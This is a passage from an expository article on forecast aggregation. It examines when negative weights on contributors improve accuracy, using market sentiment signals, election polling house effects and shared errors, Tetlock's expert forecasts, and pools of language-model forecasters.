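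Betting against a contributor may be unprofitable even if they are reliably wrong about direction. Suppose the reversed calls are right 58% of the time, gaining 1% when right and losing 2% when wrong. Over 100 equal bets, the gains add up to 58% and the losses to 84%, before costs. CXO Advisory counts every forecast equally and warns that accuracy is not the same as portfolio returns.

### The fund that bet against Jim Cramer

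Jim Cramer, a television host who recommends stocks, has a popular reputation for being wrong. In March 2023 Tuttle Capital Management launched one fund that followed his recommendations and another that bet against them. The second fund was available only briefly.

By late August 2023, the fund that followed Cramer had gained 2.2% and the fund that bet against him had lost about 4.4%, according to Fortune (2023). The fund that followed him had attracted only $1.3 million in assets and stopped trading in September. The inverse fund stopped trading in February 2024 with $2.4 million in assets, according to InvestmentNews' *Second ETF inspired by Jim Cramer closing* (2024).

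Less than a year of trading says little about whether Cramer's stock picks are anti-predictive, and the funds closed mainly because few people invested in them. Cramer's earlier record doesn't give much reason to expect a profit from reversal either. In CXO Advisory's first project, Cramer was right on 46.8% of 62 forecasts about the market, almost exactly the average for all the gurus. (Those forecasts were about the whole market, and the funds bet on individual stocks.)

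### How trading can erase a signal

Even a real contrarian signal may disappear once people know about it. Suppose optimism has pushed the market 3% above its value, and prices normally take six months to come back down. A survey that reveals the optimism comes out on Thursday morning. If a few traders know the pattern, they sell, and prices fall by 1% that day. Someone who acts on the survey that evening can gain only the remaining 2%. If many traders know it, prices fall the full 3% on Thursday, and the survey no longer predicts later returns.

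Hengelbrock and colleagues tested whether traders act on sentiment surveys by measuring market returns on publication day. Between 1987 and 1994, when the AAII spread was one standard deviation higher, the US market's return that day was about 0.09 percentage points lower. In Germany, where optimism preceded higher returns, the return that day was about 0.15 points higher. Both results are consistent with some traders acting on the surveys.

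This is also evidence against the explanation that nobody is mistaken and optimistic investors accept lower returns because the world has become safer. If that were true, news of their optimism should have raised American prices on publication day, since investors who accept lower returns will pay more for the same profits.

Trading on the release of the AAII survey probably doesn't explain why its signal faded. If traders had reacted increasingly strongly to the survey, the effect on publication day should have grown as the later effect shrank. Instead, both had largely disappeared by 2001. Traders may have learned to act before the survey came out, or the survey may have stopped measuring the kind of optimism that moves prices.

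The timing of the research doesn't show whether the signal was luck or traders erased it, either. Fisher and Statman's widely cited study of the AAII survey came out in 2000 and used data up to 1998, but the signal was already weaker from 1994 on. The best comparison would cover the period in the original study, the period between the end of its data and its publication, and the period after publication. A signal that was only luck should vanish in the second period, while one that traders erased after reading the study should vanish in the third.

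Trading on a contrarian signal doesn't always eliminate it. Betting against optimism is risky because the optimism may grow, so traders may leave just enough profit to compensate for the risk. Any profit an outsider finds in a surviving signal may be that compensation. Most forecasts outside finance don't have this problem. Reversing a bad weather forecaster's predictions, for example, doesn't change the weather.

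### Keeping only the signs that theory allows

If fitted slopes are noisy and change sign, an aggregator could use theory to decide which signs to accept. Campbell and Thompson tested this on variables that might predict American stock returns. For each forecast, they estimated the slope from past data and replaced it with zero if its sign contradicted theory. They also replaced any negative forecast of the return over cash with zero. With these restrictions, many of the variables forecast returns better out of sample than the historical average did, though the gains were small.

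The first rule works because, if the true slope is zero or positive, replacing a negative estimate with zero always brings it closer to the truth. The non-negativity constraint on a pool applies the same rule, on the assumption that forecasts tend to rise when outcomes do. For a contributor whose forecasts are expected to fall when outcomes rise, the equivalent rule would forbid positive weights.

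Setting a slope to zero when its sign contradicts theory works only as well as the theory does. Economists expect a slope of +1 for the forward premium, so in 1999–2006 this rule would have replaced the euro's slope of −5.2 with zero, and the investor would have missed a strong negative relation. But when the slope changed to +3.8 in the second period, keeping −5.2 would have added almost six times as much squared error as using zero. Zero is also a reasonable choice for short horizons, because Bussière and colleagues cite evidence that assuming no change in the exchange rate beats forecasts based on interest rates.

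The theories agree that sentiment should have a negative slope several years ahead but disagree about the next few months. The rule therefore does not help with monthly forecasts, where the Chinese index would need a positive slope but a believer in contrarian indicators would insist on a negative one. At longer horizons, it is reasonable to restrict the slope to zero or below, then shrink the estimate towards zero in case the signal has faded.

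No comparable theory applies to individual gurus. One person's opinion seldom moves the whole market, and a pundit who is bearish too often is biased rather than anti-predictive. The rule would replace any negative weight on a guru with zero. This would probably lose very little accuracy, because the group's record matches that of random timing.

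## Opinion polls and political forecasts

A pollster's results can favor one party in election after election. People who compute polling averages correct for this by adding points to the pollster's results or subtracting them. They may also reduce the pollster's weight, but they don't make it negative.

### House effects

A pollster's house effect is the steady gap between its results and those of other pollsters surveying the same race. It can come from the way the firm finds respondents or decides who is likely to vote. Silver Bulletin, the site of the election forecaster Nate Silver, estimates it by averaging all the polls, measuring how far each firm is from the average, subtracting part of the gap, and repeating these steps until the numbers settle. If a firm's polls are 3 points more favorable to Democrats than the rest, the site moves them almost 3 points toward Republicans if the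 firm polls constantly, but only slightly if it has polled once or twice.

In September 2024, Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* put the house effect of Rasmussen Reports at 2.6 points towards Republicans. The site therefore treated a Rasmussen poll with Trump ahead by 1 as if Harris led by about 2. It weights each poll separately, based on the firm's record, the sample size and the poll's age, and gives no weight to firms it suspects of faking data.

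Some polling averages leave polls unadjusted. Decision Desk HQ's *Polls Methodology* defends this approach as simpler. Strength In Numbers' *How to rig a polling average* argues that Republican-aligned pollsters were inflating Trump's approval rating in such averages.

Suppose one firm overstates the Democrats' lead by about 4 points every week but follows its ups and downs well:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
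|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Democratic lead | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Leaning firm | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Average of other firms | 4 | 3 | −1 | 6 |

The leaning firm averages 7 and the others 3, so its house effect is 4. An aggregator could treat it in several ways:

| Treatment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Reverse it (−0.5 on the firm, 1.5 on the others) | 13.25 |
| Include it unchanged, with equal weights | 5.25 |
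| Exclude it | 4 |
| Subtract 4, then use equal weights | 1.25 |
| Subtract 4, then use the best weights (0.8 on the firm, 0.2 on the others) | 0.8 |

The firm with the worst raw record should get most of the weight once the aggregator has subtracted its lean. This correction relies on the other firms being right on average, which the aggregator can't check until the election.

### Errors that all pollsters share

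The average of the other firms' polls is often wrong. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls for a given election typically shared an error of about 2 points. House effects can't reveal this error, because they measure only how far pollsters are from one another. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) reran a forecasting model on the 2016 presidential race. The model's forecast of an 80% or higher chance of a Democratic win was highly sensitive to the assumption that the shared error averages zero.

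As with the bakery's apprentice and his colleague, a negative weight could cancel a shared error. If one firm's polls overstate the Democrats' lead by 4.7 points and all the others overstate it by 2.7, a weight of −1.35 on that firm and 2.35 on the average of the others cancels the error exactly. But if the others instead understate the lead by 3.5 points and the firm still leans 2 points more Democratic than they do, the same weights understate it by 6.2 points. A negative weight on a pollster with a steady lean therefore reduces error only if the polls as a whole miss in the direction of that lean.

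### Does one miss predict the next?

The table tests the rule of subtracting the last election's miss from the current polls. A plus sign means that the polls were too favorable to Democrats. The 2.7 and 3.5 are the actual average misses of 2024 and 2026. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) measured the misses from 2016 to 2024 for the American Association for Public Opinion Research in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*. The 2026 figure comes from Morris (2026), *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, and uses a slightly different set of polls.

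| Election | Average miss | Miss after subtracting the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +3.1 | |
| 2018 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| 2020 | +4.6 | +4.5 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −5.2 |
| 2024 | +2.7 | +3.3 |
| 2026 | −3.5 | −6.2 |

From 2018 on, the rule raises the average size of the miss from 2.3 points to 4.4.

Subtracting the polls' miss in the previous presidential election would have raised the average miss of national polls from 2.0 points to 2.8 over the six presidential elections from 2004 to 2024, and left that of state polls at 2.2. The rule would have worked well in 2020, when subtracting the 2016 miss would have cut the error from 4.6 points to 1.5. Polls underestimated Republicans in both years, and again in 2024, all elections with Trump on the ballot. Isakov and Kuriwaki's *Towards Principled Unskewing* studied a similar correction, estimating what the 2020 polls in 12 battleground states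 would mean if the 2016 errors recurred. Pasek and colleagues note that polls have underestimated each party about equally often since the 1930s.

Before the 2026 midterms, Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* argued against discounting the Democrats' lead, because the polls had not overstated it in the previous two midterms. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that the Democrats were on track to win the national House vote by about 13 points, compared with 8.9 in the final polling average. Subtracting the 2024 miss would have lowered the forecast to 6.2, making it less accurate. Democrats also beat their polls in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that the polls got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

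Polling misses don't simply repeat, partly because pollsters try to fix them. Rothschild reports that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted their respondents by party or past vote, and asks whether such fixes contributed to the 2026 miss. Morris mainly blames pollsters' models of who will vote, especially those that relied most on past voting. In Morris's own autumn polls, people who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. An aggregator who subtracts the last miss may be correcting an error that pollsters have already corrected or overcorrected.

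A pollster's lean can also be mistaken for skill. Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, when the average poll was too favorable to Democrats, but not in 2022. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five pollsters in six close Senate races in 2026 and found that every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. AtlasIntel has a stronger claim to skill, because it was among the most accurate firms in 2024, when it had Trump ahead, and its final House poll in 2026 put the Democrats ahead by 14.1 points.

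Research on other countries has mainly measured the size of polling misses. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, collected more than 30,000 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries between 1942 and 2017. In the final week, the polling average typically missed a party's vote share by about 2 points, and this error didn't grow over the decades. They ignored the direction of the misses, so their results can't show whether a country's polls keep missing in the same direction. But the results do suggest how much a wrong guess about direction would increase the error. If polls always miss by 2 points and an aggregator guesses the direction correctly half the time, a 2-point correction leaves an error of either 0 or 4. The average error stays at 2, but the mean squared error doubles from 4 to 8.

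### When an older poll gets a negative weight

Subtracting the previous election's polling error from current polls gives that election's polls a weight of −1, because the error is those polls minus the result. An older poll can also get a negative weight within a single campaign, when the aggregator fits a trend.

Suppose a candidate polls at 41%, 46% and 45% in three successive weeks. A straight line fitted to the three polls gives an estimate of 46% for the last week, which is equivalent to weighting the polls by −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6. If the first poll had been 44%, the estimate would have been 45.5%. A lower first poll raises the estimate because it makes the trend steeper. Extending the line one more week changes the weights to −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. The first poll's weight is negative because of its date, not because of any fault in the pollster, so it gives an aggregator no reason to reverse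 that firm's next poll.

This extrapolation helps only if trends continue. Take two polls a month apart, with weights that sum to one. The older poll's best weight is

(variance of the latest poll's noise − covariance of last month's true change with next month's) / (variance of the gap between the polls)

A poll of 1,000 people has a noise variance of about 2.5 squared percentage points. Suppose true support typically changes by 2 points a month, a variance of 4, and a fraction m of each change recurs the next month. The covariance between successive changes is then 4m. The older poll's weight is negative only if this covariance exceeds the noise variance, which requires m to exceed 0.62. If the aggregator averages ten such polls each month, the noise variance falls to 0.25 and m needs to exceed only 0.06. With few polls, even real momentum may not justify a negative weight, because part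 of any apparent change is noise.

Silver Bulletin tunes its averages so that the current average is the best predictor of the next polls. If that tuning succeeds, past changes in the average don't help predict future ones, and last month's average should get zero weight.

### Momentum and convention bounces

*Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns* (Kaplan, Park and Gelman, 2011) contrasts two views of campaigns. In one, support follows a random walk, equally likely to rise or fall from its current level. In the other, called mean reversion, it returns to a level set by the economy and party loyalty. Neither view has the kind of momentum that would give older polls a negative weight, and under mean reversion older polls often deserve a positive one.

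American presidential candidates often gain in the polls just after their party's convention. Michael Dukakis left the 1988 Democratic convention with a 17-point lead in Gallup's poll, but four weeks later George Bush led by nine (WUSF, 2012). Bill Clinton gained 16 points at the 1992 convention and stayed ahead. If a candidate rises from 44% to 50% and a third of the gain usually fades, the best forecast is 48%, which gives the earlier poll a weight of +1/3. Extrapolating the rise would give the earlier poll a negative weight and move the forecast the wrong way.

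Erikson and Wlezien, in *The Timeline of Presidential Elections*, studied nearly 2,000 national polls from the 15 presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. They distinguish bounces, which fade, from bumps, which last, and found that conventions produce some of each. Polls from the start of the election year had almost no predictive value, but the mid-April poll leader won 11 of the 15 elections. After that, voters' intentions changed only gradually, and debates rarely caused dramatic shifts. Extrapolating poll trends therefore works poorly, since most apparent momentum in a stable race is noise or a temporary reaction.

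Bounces may also be shrinking. Good Morning America's *Harris got a polling bounce before her convention, not after* reported that Kamala Harris gained little or nothing from the 2024 convention. A weight fitted to the large bounces of the 1980s and 1990s would have discounted her post-convention polls too heavily.

### Partisans and the economy

In surveys about the economy, the relation between a group's answers and the outcome can change sign. In the week before the 2016 presidential election, Gallup found that 16% of Republicans thought the economy was getting better. In the week after, 49% did. Among Democrats, the share fell from 61% to 46%. The economy had barely changed, and Trump had not yet taken office.

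Suppose Republicans' answers form an index that rises by 5 points for each extra point of economic growth, and by 40 whenever a Republican is president:

| President | Growth | Republicans' index |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 2% | 70 |
| Democrat | 4% | 80 |
| Republican | 1% | 105 |
| Republican | 3% | 115 |

Under either president, growth is 2 points higher when the index is 10 points higher. But a regression on all four years gives a slope of −0.01, because growth happened to be higher under the Democrat. If growth had been 1% and 3% under the Democrat and 2% and 4% under the Republican, the slope would have been +0.03. An aggregator who fitted a negative weight to one pair of presidencies could easily find that the sign reverses in the next pair.

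The remedy is again to subtract a constant, but here the constant depends on the president's party. Subtracting 40 points from the index whenever a Republican is president brings the slope to +0.2 in both cases. Averaging Republicans' answers with Democrats' also helps because they move in opposite directions, although the shifts may not be equal. The slopes on investor surveys also changed sign, for reasons nobody knew, but here the date of the change is public, so the aggregator can adjust at once.

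### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting on politics or economics, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. The average expert did roughly as well as someone who gave each answer a one-third chance.

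The least accurate experts were those Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big idea. They did no better than chance overall and worse than chance on long-range questions. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas, did modestly better than chance. Experts in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

An expert can score worse than the chimpanzee without being anti-predictive. Suppose a hedgehog gives a 90% chance to one of three possible answers, and that answer is right 45% of the time. The hedgehog's Brier score is 0.45, worse than the 0.26 for always saying one-third. But the hedgehog's favorite answer is still right more often than a random one, and relabelling the 90% as 45% improves the score to 0.25. Reversing the forecasts would discard this information.

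Tetlock's experts as a whole were badly overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and so did a little under three-quarters of the events they called certain. But the events they called certain still happened about five times as often as those they called impossible, so an aggregator should pull such forecasts towards the base rate and keep their weights positive. Even the hedgehogs' poor long-range scores support a negative weight only if the answers they favored came true less often than the ones they dismissed.

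## Signed weights in pools of language models

An aggregator can put hundreds of past questions to a dozen language models at once, so a pool of models can have a much longer shared record than a pool of pundits. The models also tend to make similar errors, and overlapping errors are the most common reason a fairly good forecaster deserves a negative weight. The problem with using past questions is that a model may have read the answers during training.

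### How alike the errors are

Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models from three different companies. The correlation was almost the same (0.78) without the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with near-certainty, probably because they had seen the outcomes in training.

Errors that similar don't have to produce negative weights. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.82, but they were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.183 and 0.161. Once the aggregator has subtracted each model's lean towards "yes", GPT-4o's weight in a pool of those two turns negative only if the correlation exceeds 0.96. In a pool of all three models, with weights that sum to one, the best weights are 0.41 for Claude, 0.39 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-4o. These weights give an error variance of 0.137, barely lower than the 0.138 of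 a plain average.

Part of the 0.77, possibly a large part, arises because the questions have yes-or-no answers. Suppose two models each flip a separate fair coin to choose between forecasts of 30% and 70% on every question, and half the events happen. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts are independent, but their squared errors are uncorrelated.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, compared the squared errors of newer models. They put 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to four Claude models and two Qwen models, without web search. On questions that closed by the end of 2024, the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42. On questions that closed after mid-2025 it was 0.62, and the rise was concentrated among the Claude models. (Three of the Claude models have training data that run past mid-2025,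 so some of the later questions may not have been new to them.)

Li and colleagues think the Claude models converge on the same cautious forecasts when they can't recall an answer. That would raise the correlation even if the models shared no misunderstanding, since two models that always forecast 30% have identical squared errors. On the later questions, the Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always giving the base rate.

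The best candidate for a negative weight in this group is the smaller Qwen model, which scored 0.234. Ignoring any bias, its errors would need a correlation above about 0.88 with those of the best Claude model for it to receive a negative weight when the two are combined.

Similar errors do make extra models less useful. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models' forecasts to combine when the total number of forecasts is fixed. On yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus benchmark, the best pools combined accurate models that differed from one another. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less correlated with those of other leading models. Choosing how many forecasts to take from each model sets that model's weight, but the weight cannot be negative.

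### Fifteen models, nine negative weights

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, let the weights be positive or negative. Fifteen models without web search gave probabilities for statements from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten of the models were commercial, including GPT-5.4, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and five were small enough to run on an ordinary computer. One statement was that the Doomsday Clock would stand at 60 seconds or less to midnight by the end of January 2026.

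Douven fitted two methods to 160 statements that resolved before September 2025. One was a logistic regression, which multiplies each model's probability by a fitted weight, sums the results and converts the total from log-odds to a probability. The other was a small neural network, which can also combine the forecasts in ways that a weighted sum can't. The test used 94 statements that resolved later than any model's training data, and 44 of them turned out true.

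The table also gives two measures that ignore how confident the forecasts are. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last column is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

| Method | Brier score | Ranking score | Right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.313 | 0.498 | 51% |
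| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 | 57% |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | |

The regression gave negative weights to nine of the fifteen models. Douven argues that it exploited differences in the models' error patterns rather than just picking out the best models. In support, the absolute value of a model's weight had a rank correlation of +0.48 with how much its errors differed from the other models' errors, but only −0.08 with its accuracy.

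Douven also searched for simple formulas that imitate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's, treats the difference as log-odds, and converts it to a probability. It scored 0.243 on the 94 statements, almost as good as the regression, using only two models and giving Claude Haiku a weight of −1.

### The comparison with always saying 50%

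Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25 on the same statements, which is better than both the neural network and the average of the models. It is also better than all fifteen individual models, since the network beat them.

The regression improved on the average by 0.072, but always forecasting 50% would have improved on the average by 0.063, or seven-eighths as much. The remaining 0.009 could easily be luck, because the regression's score over 94 statements has a standard error of about 0.015 if its forecasts typically lay 15 percentage points from 50%.

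Forecasts can be pulled towards 50% without negative weights. The average's ranking score of 0.498 suggests that it contained almost no information about which statements were true. If so, moving every averaged forecast halfway to 50% would have brought the average's Brier score to about 0.266, close to the neural network's.

The regression beat the average on only 46 of the 94 statements, which also fits a pull towards 50%. Suppose the average is 80%. Forecasting 50% instead lowers the squared error by 0.39 (from 0.64 to 0.25) if the statement is false, and raises it by 0.21 (from 0.04 to 0.25) if the statement is true. If the forecasts are uninformative, 50% beats the average only about half the time but has a lower squared error on average.

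The two-model formula can only return values between 0.27 and 0.73, because the difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1. When the models are 30 points apart, it returns 57% or 43%. With forecasts this close to 50%, being on the right side for 55 of the 94 statements is enough to score 0.243, and coin tosses would get at least 55 right about one time in sixteen. The formula also had an advantage, because up to 48 of the 94 test statements were used to train the network it imitates.

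The ranking scores are better evidence for Douven. Moving every forecast towards 50% by the same proportion doesn't change their order, so it would have left the average's ranking score at 0.498. The regression scored 0.633 and the network 0.657. With 44 true and 50 false statements, the standard error of a score from guessing is 0.06, so both results are a little more than two standard errors above chance. Some combination of the models' forecasts therefore probably contained information that was lost in averaging.

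It's less clear that using this information requires negative weights, because Douven didn't fit the same regression with negative weights forbidden. A pool that gave positive weight to the few better models and zero to the rest might have ranked the statements just as well.

The lack of search may explain why the average did so badly. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that combines several runs of a language model with extensive news searches. On 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when it forecast them, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without.

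With search, the system's forecasts were instead too close to 50%. Multiplying their log-odds by 1.73 lowered the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108 on a benchmark of 498 questions. An aggregator therefore has to check whether a pool is overconfident or underconfident before interpreting the signs of its weights.

### Other sources of negative weights

Noise alone could have produced nine negative weights out of fifteen. The regression estimated fifteen weights on overlapping forecasts from 160 statements. If none of the models deserved any weight, each sign would be close to a coin toss, and fifteen tosses give nine or more tails about three times in ten. The correlation of +0.48 is also weak evidence, since with only fifteen models chance produces one at least that far from zero about 7% of the time. It also ignores the signs of the weights, so it can't show what effect the negative ones had.

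Another problem is that many of the training statements resolved before some of the models' training ended, so the answers may have been in those models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% for 70% of the statements that resolved within its training period and 44% of the later ones. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 51%.

Suppose a newer model's forecast is a general estimate plus a memory of what happened, and an older model's forecast is only the same estimate. Subtracting the older forecast from the newer one leaves only the memory, which is very useful for the 160 training statements, so a regression would give the older model a negative weight. When neither model's training data covers a statement, the subtraction removes the shared estimate and leaves very little, so the forecast ends up near 50%.

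This may be part of how the two-model formula works. Gemini Pro was on the right side for 75% of the statements within its training period, and Claude Haiku for 58%.

Douven acknowledges the contamination and sees it as a handicap for the learned methods, since they had to do well on new statements after training on contaminated ones. That is a fair defense of the test scores, but it doesn't help interpret the weights, which describe how the models' errors were related on the contaminated statements. As Douven says, it is still unknown whether the weights would be stable with clean training data.

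Some of the models may simply have ranked statements backwards. On the 208 statements that Douven collected first, all five small models had ranking scores between 0.39 and 0.45, where 0.5 is chance. The lowest score is nearly three standard errors below chance. This may be because each statement had to attract at least 75 traders. If surprising events draw more traders, the collection would include many events that a model without news would call unlikely. Reversing the models' rankings would then work on popular Manifold questions but fail on ordinary ones, much as reversing people's answers to Rosling's quiz would fail on questions not chosen for being counterintuitive.

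### When a model's disagreement is informative

Most aggregators don't have to rely on language models alone. On Douven's 208 statements, the Manifold price in August 2025 scored 0.132, while the average of the models scored 0.266. A more practical question is what weight a model should get when a better forecast is available.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, derive the answer for the Brier score. Let the gap be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and let the error be the existing forecast minus the outcome. The pool adds λ times the gap to the existing forecast, so λ is the model's weight and 1 − λ is the existing forecast's. The pool's error is then the old error plus λ times the gap, and its average square is

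average of error² + 2λM + λ²A

M is the average of gap × error, and A is the average of gap². The slope of this curve is 2M + 2λA, which is zero when

λ = −M/A

The pool's Brier score is then lower than the existing forecast's by M²/A. Because A can't be negative, the model's weight is negative exactly when M is positive. This happens when the model's forecast tends to be higher than the existing one on questions where the existing one is too high, and lower where it is too low. Dana's and Eli's forecasts were related in the same way.

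Here is an example with four events:

| Event | Market price | Model's forecast | Outcome | Gap | Market's error | Gap × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cut | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| Strike | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.14 |
| Merger | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| Treaty | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.04 |

The last column sums to 0.14 and the squared gaps sum to 0.26, so λ = −0.54. The pooled forecasts are 0.44, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.91, and the sum of squared errors falls from 0.93 to 0.85. This record is too short to prove anything, since λ would have been +0.62 if the rate cut had happened.

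If the market price already reflected all the information in the model's forecast, the market's errors would be unrelated to the gap and λ would be zero. For λ to be negative, traders must be making some of the same errors as the model, but to a lesser degree.

There is a little evidence on whether people and models make the same mistakes. Spiro compared the average errors of language models and Metaculus forecasters in five subject areas. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.87, which suggests the models had picked up people's biases from their training data. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28. With only five subject areas, and 60 questions in the later period, neither correlation is reliable.

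### What signed weights added on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues tested their method on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 2,941 came from Polymarket and Manifold, 1,513 from forecasting crowds, and 520 from sources of economic, conflict, weather and similar data. The existing forecast for each question was a market price, a crowd's forecast or the output of a set of statistical models. Four open-weight language models also gave probabilities, without searching the web or seeing the existing forecast.

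The weights on the five forecasts summed to one and could be negative. Tiwari and colleagues re-estimated them over time, using only questions that had already resolved, and fitted separate weights for each of the nine sources. They moved each source's weights towards a common set, halfway if the source had 50 resolved questions and less if it had more. They then limited the combined forecasts to between 0 and 1 and recalibrated them against past outcomes.

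After recalibration, the existing forecasts scored 0.0757. The best language model scored 0.0946, which is 25% worse, but the pool scored 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the existing forecasts (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

The same study compares signed weights with non-negative ones, using the same forecasts and the same recalibration:

| Weights | Non-negative | Signed |
|---|---|---|
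| One set for all sources | 0.07475 | 0.07428 |
| Separate set for each source | 0.07386 | 0.07319 |

Signed weights did better in both rows, by 0.0005 and 0.0007. Both differences are below 0.001, which Tiwari and colleagues chose in advance as the smallest improvement of practical interest. They give no confidence interval for either difference. With separate weights for each source, non-negative weights achieved about three-quarters of the total improvement.

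A more flexible pool with non-negative weights did as well as the signed one, scoring 0.07316. It sets the weights separately for each question, according to which forecasts did best on similar past questions. So the benefit of signed weights may have come partly from making a rigid method more flexible.

About 21% of the fitted weights were negative. These probably served mostly to exploit differences between the language models' forecasts, because the four models' weights had a positive sum on average. The average sum was 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 for the quarter with the most, so the models added little where many people had already traded or forecast.

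Showing the models the existing forecast made their own forecasts more accurate but less useful in the pool. Their Brier score improved from 0.102 to 0.098, but the correlation between their forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84. The models' total weight fell from 0.13 to 0.06, and the improvement from pooling fell by about half. An aggregator who wants informative disagreement should therefore collect the models' forecasts before showing them the market price, if at all.

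The evidence has two weaknesses. All the models' forecasts were retrospective, although every question dated from at least a month after the models' training data ended. And on a later held-out set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was 0.0023 (confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0049). This is similar to the earlier estimate, but the interval includes zero, and the set was too small to confirm a gain of that size.

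### Studies that forbid negative weights

Most studies of language-model pools allow only non-negative weights. This restriction changes a least-squares fit only when it holds some contributor's weight at zero.

Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions, covering 322 actively traded markets on five dates each. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. A regression with non-negative weights that summed to one gave the market 0.67 and the system 0.33, and the combination scored 0.106 on held-out questions. Since both weights lie between zero and one, allowing negative weights would not have changed them. The scores and weights imply that the two sets of errors had a correlation of about 0.82. At these scores, the system's weight would turn negative only if the correlation exceeded about 0.94.

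The system averages ten runs of the same model, which lowered the Brier score from 0.118 for a single run to 0.114 on the 498-question benchmark. Taking the median, or dropping the highest and lowest runs, made almost no difference. Because the runs are interchangeable, the best weights are equal, so none should be negative.

Peng and colleagues asked whether two weaker models combined can beat a stronger one. They took 70 forecasters (models with particular instructions and information) from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about future events, and sorted them into 16 overlapping groups whose members had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They tried all 1,121 pairs that excluded their group's best forecaster, fitting non-negative weights on half the questions and testing them on the other half.

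In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best single forecaster. But the researchers found those pairs by looking at the test results, and a group can have more than 100 pairs. The success rate across all pairs is a fairer measure, and it was 28% with fitted weights and 6% with a simple average.

The weights didn't have to sum to one, so part of the gain could have come from lowering forecasts that were too high overall. Peng and colleagues tested this in a control experiment and report that recalibrating individual forecasters generally couldn't explain the improvement.

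They fitted no signed weights for comparison, but both weights in each group's best pair were above zero, so signed weights would have made essentially no difference to that pair. The same can't be concluded for the other pairs, where one of the weights may have been held at zero.

The restriction to nonnegative weights probably did matter in a study of disease forecasts. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, compared Polymarket prices with FluSight, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast from many research groups. The 16 markets covered weekly American flu hospitalizations from January to May 2026. FluSight was more accurate. When the researchers mixed the two forecasts, the best weight for the market was exactly zero, and they concluded that the market adds no information to FluSight.

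They searched only mixtures with both weights between zero and one. As with Eli under the non-negativity constraint, a weight of exactly zero probably means that the best unconstrained weight is negative, since it would be a coincidence for that weight to be exactly zero. If so, the market did contain some information about FluSight's errors on those 16 weeks.

This negative weight isn't enough reason to subtract the market's forecast. The researchers chose the weights on the same 16 weeks they used to measure the scores, so a small negative value could be noise. The sign also depends on the scoring rule. Under a rule that gives credit for being close to the right number, the market's best weight was +0.18, though the improvement was only 0.6%.

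Subtraction could also produce negative probabilities. In the first flu market, traders put 7.8% of the probability on totals below the number already reported, even though the count can only go up. If FluSight gave those totals no chance, a weight of −0.1 on the market would give them a combined probability of −0.8%.

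## Human and AI forecasts of AI progress

Flu markets resolve every week against an official count, but forecasts of AI progress resolve slowly, and lately most of them have been too low. Giving negative weight to forecasters who keep missing in the same direction makes sense if they are anti-predictive or if their errors exaggerate someone else's. Forecasters who are merely slow to update need a different correction.

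### Who has been too slow

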